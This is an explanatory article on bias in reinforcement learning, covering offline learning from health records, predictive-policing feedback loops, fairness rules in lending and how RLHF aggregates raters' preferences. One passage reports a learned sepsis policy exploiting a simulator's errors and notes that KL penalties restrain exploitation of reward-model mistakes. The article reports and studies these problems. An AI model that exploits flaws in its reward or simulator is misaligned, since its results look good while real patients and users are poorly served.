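The warning is plausible, but how far it applies depends on the data's coverage. In the treatment example, adding just over 0.05 to the recorded reward for treating group B would change the agent's choice. If the hospital had treated only one patient in group B, the bonus would have to exceed 0.85. If it had treated none, there would be no reward to relabel. In the half-cheetah results, too, changing the reward made a large difference when the data included varied behaviour.

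The health algorithm was easier to correct with a new label, because every patient had a record of illness whether or not they had been in the programme.

### An objective that averages over everyone

An agent normally maximises the average return across all the people in its data. *Group-Sensitive Offline Contextual Bandits* (2025) warns that improving this average can create or widen a gap between groups. Frauen and colleagues' notation makes the reason clear. If V₁ and V₂ are a policy's average results for two groups, and p₁ and p₂ are the groups' shares of the records, the agent maximises

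V = p₁V₁ + p₂V₂

Suppose 90% of the records come from group 1, whose members gain 0.10 from a treatment, and 10% come from group 2, whose members lose 0.30. An agent that must choose one action for everyone estimates an average gain of 0.90 × 0.10 − 0.10 × 0.30 = 0.06, so it treats everyone. If group 2 is 40% of the population, the true average is a loss of 0.06, so the policy does worse than treating no one even on the average outcome the agent was trained to maximize.

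The groups compete in this way only when the agent has no access to the sensitive attribute, or when its neural network is too simple to fit both groups well. Frauen and colleagues prove that when a policy can use the attribute and take any form, some policy gives both the best possible average result and the best possible result for the worse-off group, because it can choose the best action for each group separately. When the network is too simple, the small group is likely to get the worse fit, because its errors contribute little to the average that training reduces.

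When the budget is limited, the calls one group gets also depend on how much calls would help the other group. If a live call lowers risk by 4 points in group 1 and 3 points in group 2, and there are fewer calls than patients in group 1, the agent gives every call to group 1, even if the data are completely accurate.

### A simulator fitted to biased records

To build a simulator from records, a developer fits a model that predicts the reward and next state from the current state and action. The agent then trains on the model's predictions. If the records understate how much a treatment helps one group of patients, simulated patients in that group will also respond too weakly to it.

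A simulator can also make a small dataset look large. If it turns 25 treated patients in group B into 10,000 simulated ones, and the agent counts the simulated patients, the 1/√n penalty falls from 0.20 to 0.01 without any new evidence. The agent would then treat group B, which is the right decision in this example, but it would be just as confident if the 25 patients had done unusually well by chance. A careful developer would base the penalty on the number of real patients.

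Agents can exploit a simulator's mistakes. In *Trajectory Inspection*, Ji, Oberst and colleagues (2020) examined a policy for treating sepsis that an agent had learned from a model of hospital records. They looked for patients for whom the policy recommended surprisingly aggressive treatment or the model predicted surprisingly good results, and compared the simulated course of the illness with the real one. The model was biased towards predicting discharge, even for some patients who were still on vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure), which is clinically implausible. The policy also favoured high doses of these drugs, possibly because few patients in the records had received them.

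Ji and colleagues did not compare racial groups or sexes, so this is evidence about small samples, not discrimination. But such errors are probably more common for a group with fewer patients in the records. Jiang and Xie also caution that accurate simulators of human psychology and biology are hard to build.

### When online exploration helps

An agent that learns online can try actions that are missing from the records. The usual method is optimism, which adds a bonus for uncertainty, whereas pessimism subtracts a penalty. With a bonus of 1/√n, treating group B scores 0.60 + 0.20 = 0.80 and not treating it scores 0.55, so the agent treats group B and soon collects the missing records. The interview-screening bandit that chose more Black and Hispanic applicants used this kind of bonus.

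Exploration can also correct copied decisions if the agent learns from rewards and its developer removes any penalty for departing from past behaviour. It also solves the problem of unrecorded severity, because the agent now decides who gets treated instead of the doctor, and it has no record of who is severely ill. Trials with real patients can correct a simulator's errors, but more training in the simulator cannot.

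New data would not correct a bad reward. The agent rewarded for saving money would learn from each new patient that nurse visits to group B cost more than they save. Exploration could make this worse because, as Li and colleagues note, an online agent needs a reward that is right well beyond the situations in past records. Pessimism keeps an offline agent close to decisions people have already made, which is a safeguard if those decisions were reasonable.

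New trials would not stop patients from under-reporting their pain either. If the agent can see each patient's group and measures improvement correctly, it may learn that live calls help group 2 patients who report a 4. If it cannot see the group, it will keep averaging them with group 1. Enrolling new patients in proportion to the population would correct each group's share in the average, but the agent would still maximise an average.

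These comparisons ignore how an agent's decisions may change the population it learns from, and they assume that the agent sees the outcome of each trial and that the trials are acceptable. Jiang and Xie warn that an online agent's early decisions can have serious consequences when they affect patients or customers. In the example, group B has the fewest treated patients, so its members would face the most uncertain treatment. If the treatment turned out to be harmful, trials meant to make the system fairer to them would hurt them.

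## Has this been measured in reinforcement learning systems used on people?

The clearest measurements come from health care, but most concern policies that nobody has used. Researchers train a policy on old records and then estimate how it would have treated each group. PowerED, the telephone programme for people who take opioids, is a partial exception because its agent chose the calls that patients received. However, the analysis of bias in its data concerns other policies, which researchers trained afterwards.

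### What PowerED's agent did

The agent was a contextual bandit, like the interview-screening agent that chose more Black and Hispanic applicants. It started by choosing the three calls with equal probability, then shifted towards those that seemed to lower risk in similar situations. It compared situations using the pain patients reported and how much it interfered with their lives, their opioid misuse, pain and substance use at enrolment, and the number of sessions they had received. It had no data on race, sex, age or education. When a live call and a recording looked equally good, it chose the recording to save the counsellor's time.

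Live calls fell from 33.5% of the agent's choices in the first five weeks to 16.4% after week 125, according to *An Automatically Adaptive Digital Health Intervention to Decrease Opioid-Related Risk*. Patients' reported risk also fell over the same period, most clearly among those with the most misuse at enrollment. The agent's learning may explain the improvement, but the comparison is between earlier and later patients and leaves out the trial's other arm, which received enhanced usual care.

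The trial report breaks down the agent's choices by misuse at enrolment but not by race or sex. Misuse was related to race in this trial, as 18 of the 48 patients with the highest scores were Black, compared with 9 of the 65 with the lowest. The agent chose a live call 21% of the time for both groups, so there is no sign that it offered Black patients fewer live calls, though the figures are too coarse to rule it out. Equal rates may still have been unfair if the patients with the most misuse needed a counsellor more often, because the same share of live calls would have left more of their need unmet.

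Patients completed only 316 of the 539 live calls that the agent chose for them. The published figures do not break down completed calls by race, so they can't show whether offering calls equally across races led to equal help.

### What new policies learned from the same records

Wang and colleagues trained new policies on 12 weeks of records from 207 patients, mainly to test a way of preprocessing the data. Some policies received a sensitive attribute (age, education, ethnicity or sex) as input, and others did not. Training used 80% of the data, which left about 41 patients for testing.

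The test applies the three steps of counterfactual fairness to a whole course of treatment. Wang and colleagues fitted a model of how a patient's group, past reports and past calls affect the patient's next report, then used the model to check whether the policy would choose a different call if the patient's group were different.

The decision changed in 39% to 61% of these comparisons for policies that were given the attribute, and in 8% to 21% for policies that were not. Two decisions picked independently at random from three options would differ 67% of the time, so at the upper end, changing a patient's group altered the decision almost as often as choosing at random would have. The policies given the attribute favoured younger, more educated, non-Hispanic and male patients.

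The lower range is more relevant to PowerED, whose agent was not given these attributes. Hiding the attribute removed most of the effect, but patients' reports still contained enough information about their group to change between one in twelve and one in five decisions. PowerED's agent may not have changed its decisions that often, since it used a different learning method, and no patient received a call chosen by one of the new policies.

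The percentages depend on the accuracy of the fitted model, because nobody can observe the same patient as a member of another group. The model is probably least reliable for ethnicity. Only 10 of the trial's 228 patients were Hispanic, so a fifth of the patients would include about two Hispanic patients. The trial also excluded anyone who could not communicate in English, and those patients might have reported pain differently.

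A bigger difficulty is that all the policies scored close to random choice in value, possibly because of the reward. Patients already had the best possible risk score in 81% of the weeks for which they completed a report, so there was little for any policy to improve.

When the calls look almost equally good, a trivial difference can decide which one a person gets. Suppose a policy values a live call at 6.01 and a recording at 6.00 for a man, and the other way round for an otherwise identical woman. It would always give him the live call and her the recording, even though the difference in predicted benefit is tiny and may be noise. The results are therefore decent evidence that the policies failed the counterfactual fairness test, but not that anyone would have ended up worse off. A woman could still object to getting a recording because of her sex, whether or not a counsellor would have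 lowered her score.

### A policy for Medicaid patients

A more encouraging result comes from *Reinforcement Learning to Prevent Acute Care Events Among Medicaid Populations* (Basu, Muralidharan and colleagues, 2025). Medicaid is the American public insurance programme for people on low incomes. Its care-management teams include community health workers, who often decide from experience what a patient with several medical and social problems needs first. The study used the 2023 and 2024 records of 3,175 people in Virginia and Washington. At each step the agent recommended one of nine actions, such as support for a chronic illness, help with housing or food, or waiting. It lost reward when a patient went to an emergency department or was in hospital.

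The agent was a neural network trained with SARSA, a relative of Q-learning with a slightly different target:

target = r + γQ(s′, a′)

Here a′ is the next action in the record, whereas Q-learning uses the action with the highest estimated value. SARSA therefore estimates what happens if the team makes one choice now and then carries on as usual. Basu and colleagues consider this safer because it should keep recommendations close to normal practice.

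Basu and colleagues held out 318 people for testing. To compare the teams' choices with the agent's, they used a second neural network that predicted how patients would respond to each kind of help. Under the agent's policy, the estimated share of people with an emergency visit or hospital stay fell from 58% to 46%. The gap between racial and ethnic groups narrowed from 8.9% to 5.6%, and the gap between men and women from 5.3% to 3.8%. The racial and ethnic gap was still above the 5% maximum that Basu and colleagues had set.

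It is unclear what these gaps measure. Basu and colleagues formally define a gap as the largest difference between groups in true positive or false positive rates, which suits a yes-or-no prediction better than a choice among nine kinds of help. Elsewhere they describe the same figures as differences in the rate of emergencies. They also say they assessed disparities on observed outcomes, but no team had followed the policy, so there were no outcomes under it to observe.

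The racial groups were also small. If the 318 people had the same mix as the full cohort, they included about 42 White patients, 38 Black patients, 16 Hispanic patients and 3 Asian patients. The other 218 or so were categorized as "other or multiple races", which could hide large differences among them. Even if Black and White patients had the same 58% risk of an emergency, the observed rates in samples of 38 and 42 would differ by about 9 percentage points on average, which is as large as the racial gap the study reports for ordinary care.

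The margins of error can't include errors that the simulator makes about a whole group. Basu and colleagues estimate the overall fall in emergencies at 12 points, give or take 9.8, and the narrowing of the racial gap at 3.3 points, give or take 2.2. The margin for the gap is smaller, even though a change in the gap between small groups should normally be harder to estimate than an average over everyone. Simulating the same patients under both policies does remove some of the random variation.

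Those errors could be large, because the agent departed a long way from normal practice after all.

| Type of help | Teams' choices | Agent's choices |
|---|---|---|
| Chronic condition management | 36% | 54% |
| Substance use support | Under 0.1% | 26% |
| Mental health support | 34% | 4% |
| Housing assistance | 10% | 3% |
| Food assistance | 9% | 1% |

Teams had chosen substance use support in fewer than one in a thousand decisions, so the simulator must have had almost no examples of its effects. A quarter of the agent's recommendations relied on those few examples. Basu and colleagues report that a second estimation method gave a similar overall reduction of 11.2 points. But it used the same records, and no method can show much about the effects of help that patients hardly ever received.

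The shift also matters for the fairness of the agent's recommendations. About 27% of the cohort had unstable housing and 23% lacked reliable access to food. If these needs were more common in one group, that group would lose the most help with them, and a measure based on emergency visits could miss the loss. The study does not report the agent's recommendations by race. Based on a review of patients' charts, it counts connecting food insecurity with diabetes as a strength of the agent, which is hard to reconcile with food assistance making up 1% of the agent's recommendations.

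All six researchers worked for Waymark, a company that provides care to Medicaid patients and could benefit from a favourable result. They published their code and called for a randomised trial. Without one, the reported improvement in fairness is a hypothesis that their simulator supports, and the evidence for it is weaker than the narrow margins of error suggest.

### Sepsis, stroke and a simulated waiter

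Medical researchers often apply reinforcement learning to sepsis because doctors adjust its treatment repeatedly and hospitals keep detailed records of it. *Identifying Differential Patient Care Through Inverse Intent Inference* used behavioural cloning to imitate clinicians' decisions in 9,306 intensive care cases. It also plotted the treatment that different groups had received. Women tended to get less vasopressor than men, but the plots do not adjust for how ill the patients were.

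The researchers left a quantitative comparison of policies between groups to future work. The plots are therefore a reason to look for a disparity in doctors' care, but they don't establish one in an agent's decisions.

An agent can also learn a biased policy if it doesn't adjust for how sick patients were. *Offline reinforcement learning with uncertainty for treatment strategies in sepsis* (Liu, Greenstein and colleagues, 2021) found that learned policies were biased against aggressive treatment because the patients who received the most treatment were also more likely to die. This error concerns treatment in general, not race or sex. But if one group tends to reach hospital later and sicker, a policy biased against aggressive treatment would presumably harm its members more.

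A large data set may not solve the problem. *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (2026) tests offline reinforcement learning on a registry of 129,000 stroke patients. Its fairness analysis covers 44,974 of them and compares the estimated effect of statins on disability three months after the stroke by sex and age. It does not compare what a learned policy would recommend for each group.

Doctors had prescribed statins to between 87% and 92% of patients in every sex and age group. Only 22% of patients had an estimated 10% to 90% chance of getting a prescription. For the rest, the registry contains few similar patients who received the opposite decision, so it provides little basis for judging how well statins work in each group.

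Outside medicine, Zhu, Hu and colleagues trained a simulated restaurant robot to respond when customers asked for service (*Fairness-Sensitive Policy-Gradient Reinforcement Learning for Reducing Bias in Robotic Assistance*, 2023). They measured differences between groups in how often the robot ignored people, stood at an uncomfortable distance, arrived late or moved dangerously close. With one learning algorithm, a penalty for biased behaviour lowered the average of the four differences from 0.104 to 0.082. But the difference in dangerous approaches, which Zhu and colleagues consider the most serious fault, nearly doubled from 0.079 to 0.147.

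That is a useful warning about averaging different kinds of unfairness, but weak evidence about robots. In the study, 24 volunteers judged the robot's behaviour in a questionnaire. A program randomly assigned the simulated customers' race, age and disability, so the results show little about what a robot would learn from real people's behaviour.

### Why are there so few documented harms?

These studies mostly examine decisions that a reinforcement learning agent might have made, and none identifies a person whom a biased agent harmed. By contrast, face recognition has led to known wrongful arrests, and investigators went to people's homes because of Rotterdam's model.

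In hospitals, the most likely reason is that few agents decide anyone's treatment. *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (Zhao, 2026) finds that the field has many policies learned from old records but little evidence from using them in practice. Its ladder has six rungs, from defining the decision sensibly to monitoring a system after launch. The Medicaid study and the policies trained on PowerED's records reach the third, estimating a policy's value from past data. PowerED's own agent reached the fifth, a prospective study in which it made decisions for real patients.

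Phone and app programmes are easier to test on people because a badly chosen message does less damage than a badly chosen drug dose. Any harm they cause is therefore likely to be small for each person and hard to notice. For example, a patient who gets a recorded call doesn't know that someone with the same pain spoke to a counsellor.

Perhaps nobody has tried to measure this, either. *A scoping review and evidence gap analysis of clinical AI fairness* (Liu, Ning and colleagues, 2025) examined 467 studies, all of which used retrospective data. Two thirds used only public data sets, which can show how a model performs on old cases but not what happens when a particular hospital starts using it. Only seven of the studies used a counterfactual measure of fairness. The review covers all kinds of medical AI, so reinforcement learning accounts for only part of this literature. Testing may become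 easier now that members of the PowerED analysis team have released software for training counterfactually fair policies, described in *PyCFRL* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026).

Software will not help much when the groups are too small. Suppose an agent gives live calls to 25% of one group and 20% of another. An auditor would need about 1,100 independent decisions for each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that gap at the usual level of statistical significance. PowerED had 55 Black patients, who would account for roughly 590 weekly decisions at the average rate. Decisions about the same patient are also not independent, so even a careful audit of the whole trial could easily have missed a gap of this size. Zhao warns against treating a noisy finding of parity as evidence that a policy works equally well for everyone.

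The remaining explanation is that companies do not disclose what they know. Outsiders could study the health algorithm and Rotterdam's model only because they had unusual access, and Workday's own bias tests are still confidential. An agent can be harder to audit than any of these systems because its policy may change as it learns. An auditor would need to know which version of the policy made each decision and what information it had at the time.

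Lack of use is a good explanation for intensive care, where an untested policy could kill someone. It is less convincing for online businesses, which can test an agent on many users without a clinical trial. Meta has described how it used reinforcement learning to reduce discrimination in advertising, but a company whose agent had made discrimination worse would have much less reason to report it.

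## Do an agent's own decisions make the bias worse over time?

An agent that keeps learning after launch trains partly on the results of its own earlier decisions, and those decisions determine which outcomes are recorded. If the first version of its policy was biased, the next may start from even more lopsided data. The agent's decisions may also change the people it judges. A loan can raise or ruin someone's credit score, so a lender's policy also shapes the applicants it will see next year. In mathematical models, these loops sometimes make bias worse, sometimes preserve it and sometimes reduce it. There is very little evidence about which is common in practice.

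### Patrols that produce their own evidence

Suppose two districts have equal crime, but police records list 60 incidents in the first and 40 in the second, perhaps because officers used to patrol the first more often. Each day, a system sends one patrol to the district with more records, and the patrol logs one incident. After 100 days, the records stand at 160 and 40. The first district's share has risen from 60% to 80%, and no patrol has visited the second. The police would have no reason to suspect a mistake, because every patrol found a crime where the system sent it.

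In *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017) studied a less extreme rule, in which a district's chance of a visit equals its share of the records. Their model is an urn that holds one ball for each recorded incident, red for one district and black for the other. Each day the police draw a ball, visit the matching district and put the ball back. If they find a crime, they add another ball of the same colour.

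When the districts have equal crime, the share of red balls eventually settles at a random level that depends on the starting records. With 60 red balls and 40 black at the start, that level follows a Beta(60, 40) distribution, which has an average of 60% and only about a 2% chance of falling below half. This loop doesn't make the bias worse on average, but more patrols don't correct it either.

If the districts have unequal crime rates, with patrols finding a crime on 10% of visits to one and 11% of visits to the other, the second district eventually gets every patrol, although it has only 52% of the crime. But if each district starts with 50 records, the urn model would need something like a trillion incidents before the second district had 90% of the records. Patrols shift much faster if the crime rates differ more or the system discards old records, as the commercial program PredPol does.

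Ensign and colleagues simulated two districts of Oakland, California, using estimates of drug use. The busier district should have received 57% of the patrols. In a version of the urn that gradually lost old records, that district's share moved towards 100% over 1,000 simulated days. Including crimes that residents reported reduced the error but did not remove it.

Ensign and colleagues assume that patrols should be proportional to crime. For a reinforcement learning agent rewarded for each incident found, the best policy would instead be to send every patrol to the 11% district. Correcting the records would not change that, so the police would have to change the reward.

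To make patrols proportional to crime, Ensign and colleagues propose discarding some of the incidents that patrols discover. The more often police visit a district, the larger the share of its discoveries the system drops. If two districts have 60 and 40 recorded incidents, the first gets 60% of patrols and keeps 40% of its discoveries, while the second gets 40% of patrols and keeps 60%. Multiplying the two percentages gives 24% for each district, so districts with equal crime add records at the same rate. When Ensign and colleagues filtered PredPol's data this way, its predictions were still noisy but fluctuated around the correct shares.

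The correction only works if both districts get some patrols. In the opening example, it would discard every new incident and leave the records at 60 and 40. The correction also assumes that officers discover crime at its true rate wherever they go. If they stop and search more people per visit in one district, the system will still overestimate crime there.

*A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (2026), which simulated policing in Baltimore, also found that patrols were more concentrated after about a year than on the first day. The best field evidence comes from a Los Angeles trial that compared patrols guided by an algorithm with patrols guided by crime analysts (CEBCP, *Micro Places*). *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018) found no significant difference between the two kinds of patrol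 in the proportion of arrests by racial or ethnic group.

That is some evidence against the claim that the algorithm made arrests more biased than the analysts did. But the analysts' choices may have been biased too, and the comparison does not show whether the algorithm's predictions drifted as the patrols it directed added to the records. Brantingham and Mohler had also helped develop the model behind PredPol.

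### When a fair lending rule lowers credit scores

A loop can run through people's lives as well as through the records. Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, modelled a bank that lends to two groups. Repaying a loan raises a borrower's credit score, and defaulting lowers it. The average change in a group's score is:

Δμ = Σ π(x) τ(x) Δ(x)

Here π(x) is the share of the group with score x, τ(x) is the chance that the bank lends to someone with that score, and Δ(x) is the expected change in a borrower's score. People who don't get a loan keep their score.

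Suppose repayment adds 75 points and default takes away 150, so a loan raises a borrower's expected score only if the chance of repayment is above two thirds. Of every 100 people in group A, 20 have a 90% chance of repaying, 20 have a 70% chance and 60 have a 40% chance. The bank lends to the best applicants first. (The numbers are invented.)

| Loans per 100 people in group A | Average change in score |
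|---|---|
| 20 | +10.5 |
| 40 | +12.0 |
| 50 | +6.0 |
| 60 | 0 |
| 70 | −6.0 |

The group's average score rises if the bank makes some loans but fewer than 60, stays the same at exactly 60, and falls above that. Liu and colleagues call this point the harm threshold. Whether a fairness rule raises or lowers the group's average score depends on whether the resulting lending rate is below or above the threshold.

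Suppose the bank earns 1 on each repaid loan and loses 4 on each default, so it expects to profit only from people with more than an 80% chance of repaying. Without a fairness rule, it lends to 20 of every 100 people in group A. In group B, 70 of every 100 people have a 90% chance of repaying and 30 have a 40% chance, so the bank lends to the 70.

Under demographic parity, if group A makes up 10% of applicants, the bank profits most by lending to 70% of each group, and group A's average score falls by 6 points. If group A makes up 30%, lending to 70% of it would lose too much money on bad loans, so the bank lends to 40% of each group. Group A's average rises by 12 points, slightly more than without the rule, but 30 of every 100 people in group B lose loans they would probably have repaid.

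Equal opportunity compares lending rates only among people who would repay. If group A makes up 10% of applicants, this rule would require the bank to lend to about 78 of every 100 people in the group, and the group's average score would fall by about 11 points. Equal opportunity therefore does more harm than demographic parity here, but Liu and colleagues found that in other populations it raises scores while demographic parity lowers them. It can even make the bank lend less to the disadvantaged group than it would with no rule, if the profit-maximising policy already reaches a larger share of that group's good borrowers than of the other group's.

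If the bank in this example only pursues profit, it can't lower group A's average score, because it lends only when the chance of repayment is at least 80%, and a loan raises a borrower's expected score when that chance is above 67%. Liu and colleagues prove that this holds whenever the lender's break-even point is higher than the borrower's. The condition is plausible for ordinary loans, since a bank risks the whole sum to earn the interest. It might fail for a lender whose fees are high enough to make a profit even when many borrowers default.

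The example also assumes that the bank knows how likely each person is to repay. If biased data lead the bank to underestimate how likely people in group A are to repay, it lends them too little, and fairness rules help in a wider range of cases. The model is therefore a weaker argument against fairness rules when the data are biased, which is when people usually propose them.

### What changes over many rounds

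Liu and colleagues modelled only one round of lending. In *ML-fairness-gym*, Srinivasan (2020) describes simulations in which D'Amour and colleagues at Google extended the model to 100 rounds. A lender that followed equal opportunity sometimes set a lower threshold for lending to the disadvantaged group. The gap in credit scores between the groups ended up wider than under a lender that only maximised profit, although the disadvantaged group received many more loans. Whether that group was worse off depends on how much a loan is worth to someone who may default on it.

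The simulations also showed that equal opportunity in every round does not guarantee equal opportunity overall. Suppose a lender approves 50% of creditworthy applicants from each group in the first year and 90% in the second. If group 1 has 80 creditworthy applicants in the first year and 20 in the second, while group 2 has 20 and then 80, the lender approves 58 of the 100 in group 1 and 82 of the 100 in group 2, a gap that an auditor would miss by checking each year separately.

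The direction of the long-term effect depends on how people respond to the decisions. *How Do Fair Decisions Fare in Long-term Qualification?* (2020) found that the same fairness rule can have opposite effects on a group's qualifications, depending on how people are assumed to respond.

An agent's decisions may also lead people to stop applying. Palit, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Simulating Eutopia*, built a lending simulator in which approvals encourage a group to apply and wealthier groups apply more. The simulation had 12,000 men and 12,000 women, and the men started out wealthier. One reinforcement learning agent was penalized for approving creditworthy men and women at different rates. It soon made approval rates almost equal, but men applied about four times as often and gained about four times as much wealth. The share of women who received a loan in each period peaked at 5% to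 7% and then fell to 1.8%.

Another agent was penalised for the gap in wealth instead. It ended with an average gap of 47, compared with 1,087 for the agent that equalised approvals, and it earned about two thirds of the maximum profit. This is good evidence that the gap in outcomes can grow even when decisions are equal. It is weaker evidence for the penalised agent's policy, because defaulting costs borrowers nothing in this simulator. More lending could therefore never make anyone poorer, so the simulator could not reproduce the harm that Liu and colleagues described.

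### Learning how people will respond

A lender rarely knows in advance how applicants will respond to its decisions. In *Long-Term Fairness with Unknown Dynamics*, Yin, Raab and colleagues (2023) had agents learn these responses by acting. The state was the distribution of qualifications in two groups, and each action set one cut-off per group. The agents tried to keep both prediction errors and unfairness low over an episode of many decisions.

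One of them, R-TD3, used deep reinforcement learning. It minimised the sum of

(1 − λ) × loss + λ × disparity

where λ rose steadily from near 0 at the start of the episode to 1 at the end. The agent could therefore tolerate some inequality early on if that led to a more equal population later.

Yin and colleagues compared the learning agents with short-sighted policies that considered only the current round. In a simulation based on American census data, a short-sighted policy with a penalty for unequal acceptance rates made both the groups' qualification rates and their acceptance rates more unequal. The learning agents moved both groups towards high qualification rates. In another simulation, accepting many people early brought more correct acceptances at first but lowered qualifications later. A learning agent gave up some of the early gain and did better over the whole episode.

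The simulated populations followed a fixed rule from evolutionary game theory, and the agents could train on them for thousands of episodes. A real lender would face one population, whose behaviour also changes for reasons unrelated to the lender's decisions. Yin and colleagues acknowledge that only a trial on real people could validate the approach, and that such a trial may be "practically and ethically fraught".

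### What fairness costs in the short and long term

Looking further ahead can also change what a fairness rule costs the decision-maker. Shahin Jabbari, who helped devise the first fairness rule for reinforcement learning, returned to this question in Jabbari and Wang (2026), *Price of Fairness in Short-Term and Long-Term Algorithmic Selections*. Their rule limits the gap between two groups' average scores after the decisions to at most α. The price of fairness is the share of profit that the rule costs in the worst case:

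price = 1 − (best profit under the rule) / (best profit without it)

In a single round, the price approaches 100% as α approaches zero, even if the two groups start with almost identical scores. Over many rounds, it can fall to almost nothing if the lender lends to everyone whose score is expected to rise as a result, including people who are not yet profitable.

In the earlier example, a borrower with a 70% chance of repaying costs the bank 0.5 per loan, while one with a 90% chance earns it 0.5. Suppose four loans are enough to raise the chance from 70% to 90%, and the borrower keeps coming back. With a discount factor of 0.9, lending to this person is worth about 1.6 to the bank, but with a discount factor of 0.5, the bank loses about 0.9. A patient bank would make the loans, unless it expected the borrower to move to a competitor once their credit improved.

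The low long-run price depends on strong assumptions. Scores have a maximum, so the gap closes as members of both groups reach it. One of the proofs also assumes that people with the maximum score never default, and that each successful loan cuts a borrower's chance of default by at least two thirds. The policy never lends to people who would probably lose both money and points. In the example, that excludes 60 of every 100 people in group A and 30 of every 100 in group B. Jabbari and Wang also simulated a million people over 100 rounds without meeting all of these assumptions, and the investment policy still narrowed the gap and earned more than the alternatives, including one that maximised immediate profit.

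Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness*, looked for cases where a fairer policy ends up better for both sides. They considered a rule that helps the worse-off group without lowering anyone's acceptance rate. Giving this rule more weight can benefit the lender if approving a borderline applicant from that group leaves that person less costly to the lender than rejecting them would.

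But a gain for the lender does not always mean that borrowers are better off. If the lender's loss function counts wrong predictions, the lender can benefit when borrowers become less likely to repay. Someone with a 50% chance of repaying is hard to classify, but if a default lowers that chance to 10%, the lender can reject the person next time and be right nine times out of ten.

### Who bears the cost of exploration?

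Apart from the Los Angeles trial, the evidence on these loops comes from mathematical models and simulations. Some start from real credit scores or census data, but none uses observations of how real people responded to a policy over time. *FairSense* (2025), a tool for simulating long-term fairness, treats such results as "what-if" analysis, which is only as reliable as its model of the world. According to Palit and colleagues, measuring long-term harm directly would mean using rules that researchers expect to fail, which would be unethical and incompatible with fair-lending law.

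Smaller experiments could still fill gaps in the record. In the two-district example, if the police chose the district by coin toss on 20 of the 100 days, the second district would get about 10 visits and the first about 90, so the records would end at 150 and 50. The raw counts would still be misleading, but an analyst who compared incidents per visit would find that crime was equal in both districts.

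The people in such trials often don't benefit from them. On average, a trial loan to someone with a 40% chance of repaying costs the bank 2 and lowers the borrower's score by 60 points. What the bank learns mostly helps later applicants. As in the earlier treatment example, the group with the fewest records would also face the most trials. Yin and colleagues prove a limit on one agent's total unfairness while it learns, but the limit would allow much of the unfairness to fall on the first people the agent makes decisions about.

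Exploratory trials are easier to justify when they give people something they want. If the interview-screening bandit was wrong about an applicant, the firm lost some time and the applicant had an unsuccessful interview. A lender could absorb more of the risk by keeping trial loans small or not reporting defaults to credit agencies. Extra patrols and fraud investigations are harder to justify because they burden people who may have done nothing wrong. Choosing at random from the whole population at least spreads that burden more evenly than focusing on a group with few records.

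Valdrighi and colleagues mention deciding bail by coin toss as an example of exploration that raises ethical concerns. A court could avoid part of the problem by randomizing only among defendants it would otherwise detain and releasing some of them, since it already learns what happens to the defendants it releases. No one would be jailed to collect data, but the public would bear the risk of any crimes the extra released defendants committed.

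## How does bias enter through human preference ratings?

A lender can use repayment as the reward, but no recorded event shows whether a chatbot gave a good answer. Developers of language models therefore pay people to compare answers and build the reward from their choices. The agent can then end up maximising a reward that reflects the raters' prejudices and the developer's decision about how to combine the views of raters who disagree.

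### From comparisons to a policy

The process usually starts with a language model that has already learned to follow instructions by imitating example answers. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, set out the usual next steps. The model writes two answers to a prompt x, and a rater picks the better one. A reward model then learns to give each answer y a score r(x, y) that predicts such choices. Most developers use the Bradley-Terry formula, in which the chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between their scores:

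P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(x, A)) / [exp(r(x, A)) + exp(r(x, B))]

Finally, reinforcement learning adjusts the language model. The prompt is the state, the answer is the action, and the policy π maximises

average r(x, y) − β × KL(π, π₀)

Here π₀ is the starting model, and KL (the Kullback-Leibler divergence) measures how far the policy's probabilities have drifted from it. The penalty stops the policy from exploiting the reward model's mistakes too freely, and a larger β keeps it closer to where it started. The best possible policy gives each answer a probability proportional to

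π₀(y | x) × exp(r(x, y)/β)

### How a minority's preference disappears

Suppose 80% of raters prefer A and 20% prefer B. The odds are 4 to 1, and the reward model fits them exactly when it scores A higher than B by ln 4, or about 1.39. If the starting model gave the two answers equally often, the trained model's odds of giving A rather than B are 4 to the power 1/β. It gives A 80% of the time when β is 1, and about 94% of the time when β is 0.5. The table shows the same calculation for other majorities.

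| Raters who prefer A | Trained model gives A, β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 52% | 60% |
| 60% | 60% | 69% | 98% |
| 80% | 80% | 94% | Over 99.99% |

Values of β as low as 0.1 are realistic. Choi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2026) found in *Fairness Aware Reward Optimization* that their method worked most reliably with β between 0.03 and 0.1.

*On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) calls the extreme case "preference collapse" and points out that it can happen even when the reward model represents the raters perfectly. The result also depends on the starting model. If that model already gave A 90% of the time, the trained model gives A 97% of the time even when β is 1. A view that was rare in the text the model first learned from can therefore stay rarer in its answers than among the raters.

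Xiao and colleagues replace the penalty with a bonus for variety, chosen so that the best policy gives each answer as often as the reward model predicts people would prefer it. In their experiments, this reduced the mismatch by 29% for one language model and 41% for another.

Matching the raters' proportions isn't obviously fairer. If 80% of users prefer A, as the raters do, and the model gives A to a random 80% of users and the other answer to the rest, 68% get the answer they prefer, including a fifth of the minority. If it always gives A, 80% get the answer they prefer, but nobody in the minority does. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) argues for learning what each user wants, which would satisfy everyone in this example. That seems right for preferences about style, such as blunt or careful answers, but much less so when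 a user's preference is itself a prejudice.

When raters compare more than two answers, averaging their preferences can protect a minority. Suppose 60% of raters rank three answers A, C, B from best to worst, and 40% rank them C, B, A. Halpern and colleagues explain that a reward model free to give each answer any score will rank the answers by how often raters prefer them to a randomly chosen alternative. A wins 60% of these comparisons, C wins 70% and B wins 20%, so C comes first although most raters prefer A to C. Ranking answers this way favours those that few people object to, which can make a model bland.

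Many developers remove this protection by taking a majority vote on each pair before training the reward model. A wins both of its votes, so it comes first. In the two-answer example, the same step would turn an 80% majority into a unanimous one.

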